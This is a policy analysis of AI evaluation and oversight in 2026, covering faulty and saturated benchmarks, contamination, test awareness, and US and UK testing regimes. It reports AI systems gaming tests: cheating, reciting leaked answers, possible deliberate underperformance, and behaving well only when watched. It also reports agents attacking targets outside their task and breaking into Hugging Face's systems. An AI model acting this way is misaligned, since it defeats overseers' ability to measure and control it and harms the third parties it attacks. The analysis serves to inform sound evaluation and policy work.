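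The best models had reached 80.3% on this set, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count of faults, only 531 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Faulty tasks can therefore push a score up as well as down. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

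Faulty tasks matter most when a model scores near a threshold. If 30 of 100 tasks were impossible, a model would have to solve 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%, to reach a threshold that officials had meant to set at 60%. The best protection is to audit the benchmark before it affects any release, then correct it and rescore older models. Audits are slow and can miss faults. SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark, came from a review in which three experts checked each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI later examined 138 of the 500 that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138.

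### Benchmarks that wear out

When Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the tier was no longer useful for ranking the best models. Epoch AI had corrected and removed problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but these changes cannot account for a rise of that size.

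The same thing has happened to hacking tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Sol had scored 78.5%. Once models reach the top score, a benchmark can still show that a model is above a threshold, but not how far above. A model slightly more dangerous than the last one would get the same score as a model ten times more dangerous. AISI found that even with its usual cap on tokens, its longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to show where the best models start to fail.

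One way to keep a benchmark's answers from leaking is to use problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open mathematics problems, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%, so scores have plenty of room to rise.

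The nearest equivalent in hacking would be to ask models to find unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Those answers could not leak either, but any vulnerability a model found could be used in real attacks until somebody fixed it. Programs also differ in how many undiscovered flaws they contain, so the scores would be difficult to compare.

### Leaked answers and practice

Benchmark tasks from public sources often end up in models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could recite parts of some problems or solutions. Gemini reproduced details of one fix when given little more than the task's identification number.

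Leaks can also hide faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one, the tests required a parameter with a particular name, which the instructions did not mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

Testers can reduce the risk by keeping their tasks private, as NIST (2026) does in its closed testing environment. But the tasks still pass through the developer's computers whenever testers use a model over the internet, so the developer has to promise not to keep or study them. Testing a copy of the model in a government facility would avoid this, but the developer would have to hand over the weights.

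A developer can also raise a score without seeing any official tasks, by training its model on many similar ones. The higher score is accurate if the model has become better at hacking generally, but too high if it has only learnt patterns specific to the benchmark, such as where flags are usually hidden. A developer that wanted a low score could instead train its model to do badly on tasks that resemble the government's. Tasks in an unfamiliar format would help to expose both inflated and deliberately lowered scores.

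When a developer has seen only some of a benchmark's tasks, outsiders can check for an unfair advantage by comparing its model's results on the exposed and hidden tasks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in Epoch AI's analysis, while Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the hidden problems (25%) and three of the exposed ones (11%), which gives no sign that OpenAI's access helped. These numbers are small, and a similar check on a government benchmark would need far more tasks.

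### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warning that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment, and GPT-6 Astra detected signs that UK AISI's simulated internet was not real.

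A model's awareness that it is being tested probably distorts a test of skill less than a test of conduct. A model that recognises a hacking exercise may still try its best, since the testers have asked it to solve the exercise. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass any conduct test it recognises, and may then behave badly with customers. There is some reassurance for now, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat in pursuit of goals beyond the task they are given.

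METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. By the same reasoning, a cleaner record in a later model could be a bad sign if the model had learnt to hide its misbehaviour. METR thinks an ordinary test before release cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

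Testers can use a tool from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) to measure how reliably models can tell a given test from ordinary use. It works with any test written for Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. Officials could use the results to replace the tasks that models recognise most easily and to decide how much to trust good behaviour on the rest. They would have to repeat the measurement for each new model, because a more capable model may notice clues that its predecessor missed.

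### What a perfect hacking score leaves out

Even if testers fixed all of these problems and measured a model's hacking ability exactly, they would still know only one of the things that make it dangerous. Hacking ability is also several skills. Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym, so its rating under a common review standard would depend heavily on which of the two the standard used.

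A hacking score is also very weak evidence of a model's biological abilities, which the American threshold for covered frontier models leaves out. Biological tests need their own specialists and enough time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, had agreed to five business days with Astra before its release but got four, NPR reports. It narrowed its assessment as a result. Under the industry standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

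An agent's skill doesn't show whether it will stay within its instructions either. Astra attacked targets outside its task in UK AISI's simulation but never in OpenAI's own test, and its hacking scores could not have predicted this difference. Safeguards need a separate test too. Of two models with the same hacking score, one might have filters that an amateur can get past in ten minutes, while the other's hold up against specialists for days.

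Conditions after release also differ from those in the test. In its April ranges, AISI did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, which made the test too easy. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that tests can also understate a model's ability, since users may find settings after release that bring out much more than the testers saw. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results vary even more when testers evaluate a whole product, or several agents working together, rather than a single model.

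### Designing a threshold around the errors

Most ways for officials to make better use of imperfect scores leave developers less sure of what will happen to their models. The exception is a fixed protocol, which companies can run themselves beforehand, but it becomes less accurate as better harnesses appear. For a release decision, officials could keep the fixed test for comparison and add a run with the best settings they can find, though developers could only guess at the score from that second run.

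Keeping a benchmark's tasks hidden makes rehearsal less informative, though practice tasks help. Replacing the tasks regularly adds the risk that the next set will be harder. Officials can check for this by rerunning older models on the new set, and can adjust the threshold if all of them score lower than before.

With a single cut-off of 60, a model that scores 61 gets the full review and one that scores 59 doesn't, although sampling error alone is larger than the gap between them. Officials could replace the cut-off with a band. For a test of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the band would run from 50 to 70. Models scoring below 50 would be exempt, models above 70 would get the full review, and models in between would be tested again on 100 new tasks. Combining the two tests would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

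Birch's developer, which expects a score of 55, would have to plan for a second test without being sure of the result. In exchange, one lucky or faulty task could no longer delay it by a month. The band also has edges, but a model that lands just inside one faces only more testing. If the band were so wide that most frontier models fell inside it, the second test would become the real threshold, and officials would have lengthened the process for most companies without settling much.

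Expert judgement can deal with problems that no scoring rule anticipates. In its report on Sol, for example, METR did not trust the precise-looking 11.3 hours that its usual rule would have produced if applied mechanically. NIST also accepts, in its draft guide to automated benchmarks, that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. But judgement is the least predictable option, since two panels of experts could disagree about the same transcripts. It also brings back the official discretion that companies complained about in 2026. Using experts only for models inside the band, where the score can't settle the matter, and requiring them to write down their reasons would limit that discretion.

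### Hidden tasks and outside checks

Secrecy keeps a benchmark's answers out of training data, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. FrontierMath, whose first 300 problems were complete in February 2025, kept most of its problems private, so few people could check them. Companies advertised scores on it for more than a year before Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026. That version addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru.

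Publishing benchmarks has not worked much better for getting their mistakes fixed. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI released its audit. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's audit that found 15–24% of that benchmark's tasks unsolvable. The outsider reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. Publication let people look for mistakes, but someone still had to check the tasks and someone else had to act on the findings.

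Mistakes in a benchmark are also easier to fix than leaks. When Epoch AI found a fault in its grading of a Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it could rescore the answers that models had already given. But once a model has trained on a solution, nobody can be confident of removing it, and the task is no longer a reliable test of that model or, probably, its successors. Keeping tasks secret while they are in use therefore seems justified, provided that someone independent of both the testers and the developers audits them. Another country's institute could do this without making the tasks public.

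The argument for keeping the tasks secret does not apply to the method, because knowing the number of attempts, the computing budget and the rule on cheating would not help a model recite an answer. NIST suggests that testers who cannot publish everything share a representative sample of tasks, the settings they used and how they reviewed the transcripts. A company could then at least check whether the sample tasks were sound and whether its competitor was tested under the same conditions.

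Officials could also publish tasks after retiring them, when a leak would no longer affect anyone's score. Outsiders could then check whether faulty tasks had pushed an earlier model over the threshold. With a hacking benchmark, officials would have to withhold any task that describes a weakness still present in real systems, and some systems go unpatched for years.

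## Publication, independence and consequences

Even an accurate score does little to raise public confidence if officials keep it secret, if the testers depend on someone with a stake in the result, or if nothing happens when a model does badly. In early December 2026, the American scheme had problems in all three areas. Britain published much more, but its testers had no power to stop a release either.

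### The secrecy of the August framework

The August framework is seven pages long. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes it as a Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Companies commented on a draft, and officials then showed them the final version without letting anyone copy it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, only participating companies would get the details. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but leaves officials free to publish or withhold the framework.

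The document's length and title came out through a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the group was suing to enforce the request. Protect Democracy later narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records totalling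 60 pages and withheld all of them.

To withhold the framework itself, the government relied on three of the act's exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and internal discussions and legal advice. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's argument that national security tests could contain classified information. A spokesperson added that officials need not "broadcast" even unclassified information to everyone.

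Protect Democracy did not ask for the hacking tasks, whose secrecy is easy to defend. An attacker would probably not benefit from knowing which office a company should contact or how long officials keep a model. The names of the trusted partners are a harder case, because thieves could use a list of organisations with an unreleased hacking model to choose targets. The government could black out those names and release the rest, but it says it cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages.

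Some of the legal grounds also look weaker than others from outside. The spokesperson's remark implies that the White House is withholding some unclassified material. The exemption for internal discussions fits awkwardly with a finished document that officials have shown to private companies. But a judge can read the pages privately and may still side with the government.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September, saying that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews frontier models, Semafor reported. Protect Democracy's main concern is that officials could influence which models reach the public, and who gets them, under rules that neither Congress nor the public has seen. A company that officials treated badly would also struggle to show that they had broken their own rules.

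The framework contains no process for companies to report publicly when a model causes harm before its release, according to Axios. Such harm occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Congress has not defined what counts as an AI incident or decided who should investigate one, and state laws do not cover the breach. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not directly to the public.

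OpenAI published its own reporting procedure in September, after identifying six more incidents. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, explains that the procedure is voluntary and uses outside auditors for complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told her that such efforts were good but "only based on their goodwill".

### What CAISI stopped publishing

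CAISI used to be the government's main source of public test results. In June, the week after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model evaluation.

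Even before that, the Commerce Department's announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared from the department's website. It was published on 5 May and gone by 11 May, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Journal's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to remove it.

CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the halt was not total. But the Associated Press still described the centre as silent in November, three months after the White House said the framework was complete. By then, setting up the review procedure was a poor explanation for withholding results.

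The government's decisions are harder to judge when CAISI does not publish its test results. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export-control directive took it offline in June, and the results had little influence on the decision. Even a one-page public summary would have let outsiders check whether the restriction was consistent with the government's own evidence.

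UK AISI's practice shows that a government can publish a good deal about its testing without giving attackers the means to do harm. The institute described what its Zero Energy range was for, how the models performed and which setup error had helped them. It also published an account of its failure to contain agents in July. Some of its findings reach the public through developers. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. UK AISI's larger staff may explain the difference, but CAISI may also have found flaws that officials would not let the companies describe.

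The British practice has weaknesses too. UK AISI chooses what to publish and when, and its Zero Energy result came out about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Developers write their own documentation, so they can put an awkward finding deep in a long document and leave it out of the launch announcement.

### CAISSI's money, leadership and reporting line

By November the American centre, CAISSI, was small and its leadership was unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as having no permanent head, with the director of its parent body, NIST, filling in. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. According to the Journal, some officials thought Burns had lost the job because of the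 administration's feud with Anthropic.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That puts the British budget at around $80 million, close to the $84 million the Institute for Progress thought the American centre would need. In July, Transformer gave a lower ratio of almost six to one, perhaps because it used the larger operating budget of $15 million. Computing is a fairly small expense, since even 96 runs of a difficult hacking test cost tens of thousands of dollars. Specialists cost much more. If each cost $300,000 a year in salary and support, $10 million would pay for about 33 people and nothing else.

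Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the industry. An administration angry with one company could also publicise that company's bad results and keep its competitors' results private. An informal arrangement makes either kind of interference harder to prove, since it may leave little record of who saw a draft or asked for a change.

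Others think that being closer to the president could raise the centre's standing and perhaps its budget. They have a point, because distance from the White House did not give CAISI much influence. Transformer describes it as peripheral to the decisions about Anthropic and OpenAI in June, despite having some of the best technical staff in Washington. UK AISI is also close to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director appointed in September 2025 had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Those links appear to help it, and because it publishes its methods and results, outsiders have some chance of noticing if political pressure changes them. They would not have that chance with CAISSI if it published nothing.

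The administration is also moving AI policy towards the intelligence services. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that this treats safety as a matter for executive secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights (full Associated Press text, reprinted in Head Topics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*).

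### Who pays the outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can fill some of the gap, but most need something from the companies whose models they test. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that it receives computing credits from developers it works with, and that OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models before release.

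Evaluators and AI companies also have personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, although the government recruits from the same small group. Christiano, for example, was CAISI's head of AI safety in July.

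These ties do not show that METR softened its findings. METR published a report on how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which OpenAI probably did not welcome. The bigger risk is probably that a developer could respond to a harsh report by limiting what the evaluator sees or by not giving it the next model at all.

| Tester | Who pays | Who grants access before release | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
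| UK AISI | British taxpayers | The developer | UK AISI; developers also report some findings |
| CAISSI | American taxpayers | The developer | Government officials, who halted publication in June 2026 |
| METR | Not frontier developers, though some supply computing credits | The developer | METR |
| Auditor under the September accord | Presumably the company that hires it | The company | The accord does not specify |

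Hatheway proposes a network of university and non-profit institutes, with their own computers and stable funding from governments and philanthropists, that would test models before and after release and publish the results. This funding would protect them from commercial pressure, but they would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model unless a law required access. The companies behind November's Paris call promised to permit some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce that promise.

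Other candidates also have problems. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations leave out how often models create software vulnerabilities. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. These developers have the expertise, but each would be inspecting a competitor's most valuable secret.

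### What happens after a bad result

Suppose officials find that a model can take over a hospital's network and has weak safeguards. Executive Order 14409 does not prevent the developer from releasing it the next day, or penalise a developer that refuses the review. Officials would have to persuade the company or use another law, as they did with the export-control directive. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers.

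Courts can hold AI companies liable, but usually only after someone has been harmed. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful whether or not a government has reviewed the model. It works poorly when the damage could exceed what a company can pay, or when victims cannot tell which model an attacker used.

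The September accord was the administration's main response to the incidents of 2026. Leaders of Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed it with Trump. Microsoft, which has testing agreements with both CAISSI and UK AISI, did not sign. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out the four commitments. The companies met Trump's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates to carry them out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

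| Commitment in the accord | Date set on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks these controls and gets problems fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
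| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These dates improve on the original text. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticised the original wording. The companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement. By law, the committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. After 31 December, anyone will at least be able to ask whether each company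 has hired an auditor, so that part is now verifiable, though still not enforceable.

Under these dates, companies can hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for their controls. An auditor could use January to learn how the company works, but would not yet have agreed minimums to judge it against. The announced dates do not include one for a first audit report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who ask different questions. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to common accounting and auditing standards, and those who audit companies listed in America answer to a regulator that can ban them.

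Trump called the accord "morally binding". Public promises can also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers. It might bring a case against a company that advertised an independent audit that never took place. But the accord's loose wording would make many broken promises hard to prove, and Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The day after the signing, Duball also described a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team can find a problem and still be overruled, which is a good reason for the accord's outside auditors and board committees.

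### What car crash tests have that AI reviews lack

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration keeps its crash ratings separate from its legal requirements. In its frontal crash test, a car carrying dummies hits a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour. Anyone can read the procedure, and carmakers can rehearse it. The agency publishes the result as a one-to-five-star rating, which appears on the window sticker of new cars.

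The star ratings are advice to buyers, and a manufacturer can legally sell a car with a poor rating. Separate federal safety standards set the legal minimum for seat belts, airbags, crash protection and the like. American carmakers certify that their models meet these standards and do not need the agency's approval before selling them. The agency buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall if a model fails. A government can therefore set a legal minimum without requiring a licence.

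This could work for AI systems such as Birch and Cedar, the invented models with expected hacking scores of 55 and 71. The government would publish the protocol, including the number of attempts and the computing budget, but keep the tasks hidden. It could award stars for a model's safeguards, perhaps two if specialists got past them in five hours and four if they needed 40. It could not convert the hacking scores directly into stars, because they don't measure the safeguards.

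Suppose the law required any model scoring above 60 on hacking to have safeguards that last at least 20 hours. If both models' safeguards failed after five hours, both would get two stars. Birch's developer could still release Birch, and customers would see the poor rating. Cedar's developer would have to improve the safeguards before releasing Cedar. Both companies would know the rule before they started, and officials could not quietly apply a different one to a company they disliked.

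The comparison with car safety regulation has a few limits. Crash-test conditions stay the same from one test to the next, but attackers share new jailbreaks, so a safeguard rating could be out of date within weeks. Regulators can buy a car without the manufacturer's help, but they need the developer's help to test an unreleased model. Companies can recall cars and withdraw models that run on their own servers, but they can't recall open weights. Some checks on AI would therefore have to happen before release, whereas American car law mostly relies on the manufacturer's own assurances until the car is on sale.

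### The case for staying voluntary

Models improve so quickly that hacking tests soon become too easy for them, which is a serious reason to avoid fixed legal rules. If Congress had written The Last Ones into a statute in spring 2026, officials might still be running it in December, when it could no longer separate the best models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. A voluntary scheme can start with a rough test and replace it a month later. Executive Order 14409 led to a framework within about two months, which is very quick by the standards of federal regulation.

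Developers may also be more candid when they do not fear punishment. Under the voluntary schemes, companies have given testers versions of their models with fewer protections and unpublished details of their safeguards. If every finding could delay a launch, companies would have reason to involve their lawyers in the meetings. They might share only what the law required and not mention a weakness the testers had missed.

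People who can do the work are also scarce. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays far more than universities can. A White House official told Curi that companies have the most expertise and "every right, reason and ability" to slow down their own models. If Congress required CAISSI to review every frontier model on its present budget, companies might have to wait, or officials might approve models after a superficial check. Either outcome could be worse than a careful voluntary review of three or four models.

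Supporters of the accord also see it as a way to find out which rules work. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. Zuckerberg called it "a start". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A year of audits would give lawmakers a better idea of what to require, provided someone outside the companies could read the results.

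### The case for a legal duty

Voluntary review is weak because the developer with the most to hide can decline it. A legal duty would prevent this among the companies it covers, and would stop them from gaining a head start by skipping review. Hatheway argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and compares AI with medicines, where the law requires companies to run clinical trials under a public framework. The companies run the trials, but the regulator sets the conditions and can refuse approval.

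Developers face threats even under the present scheme, which weakens the argument from candour. Officials restricted Anthropic's models after years of cooperation, so a developer already has reason to be careful about what it tells them. A law could make candour safer by setting out what officials may do with a finding and how a company can appeal. Aviation has many binding rules, yet pilots who report their own mistakes to the American aviation reporting system run by NASA get limited protection from penalties.

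On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make reviews mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether models pose serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a broader review than under the executive order, which focuses on hacking. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days for its review and could get another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

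Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The argument is persuasive for classified attack methods but less so for biology, where much of the expertise is outside the intelligence agencies and the NSA would have to obtain it within the bill's deadline.

The bill allows deployment if the government misses its review deadline. This protects companies from an endless review, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time. A review that takes the full 60 days could still hurt a company, since a leading model typically keeps its lead for less time than that, although competitors' covered models would face the same review.

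Compulsory review would not necessarily be public. The bill relies on the NSA, which is normally secretive, so outsiders could know that every covered model had passed without knowing what the tests were. Publication does not require a new law. The White House could at any time release the unclassified parts of the framework and let CAISSI publish again. Congress sets the centre's budget, but raising it would place no new duty on developers.

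The European Union already has powers that the American reviewers lack. Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing such models, so the act is closer to American car regulation than to medicines licensing.

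Some American states have also gone beyond voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own ways of managing risk, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. Singer and colleagues call this "trust but verify" and report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 also requires companies to undergo outside audits. If OpenAI or Anthropic hired an auditor in December to honour the accord, it would therefore be preparing for a legal requirement in at least one state.
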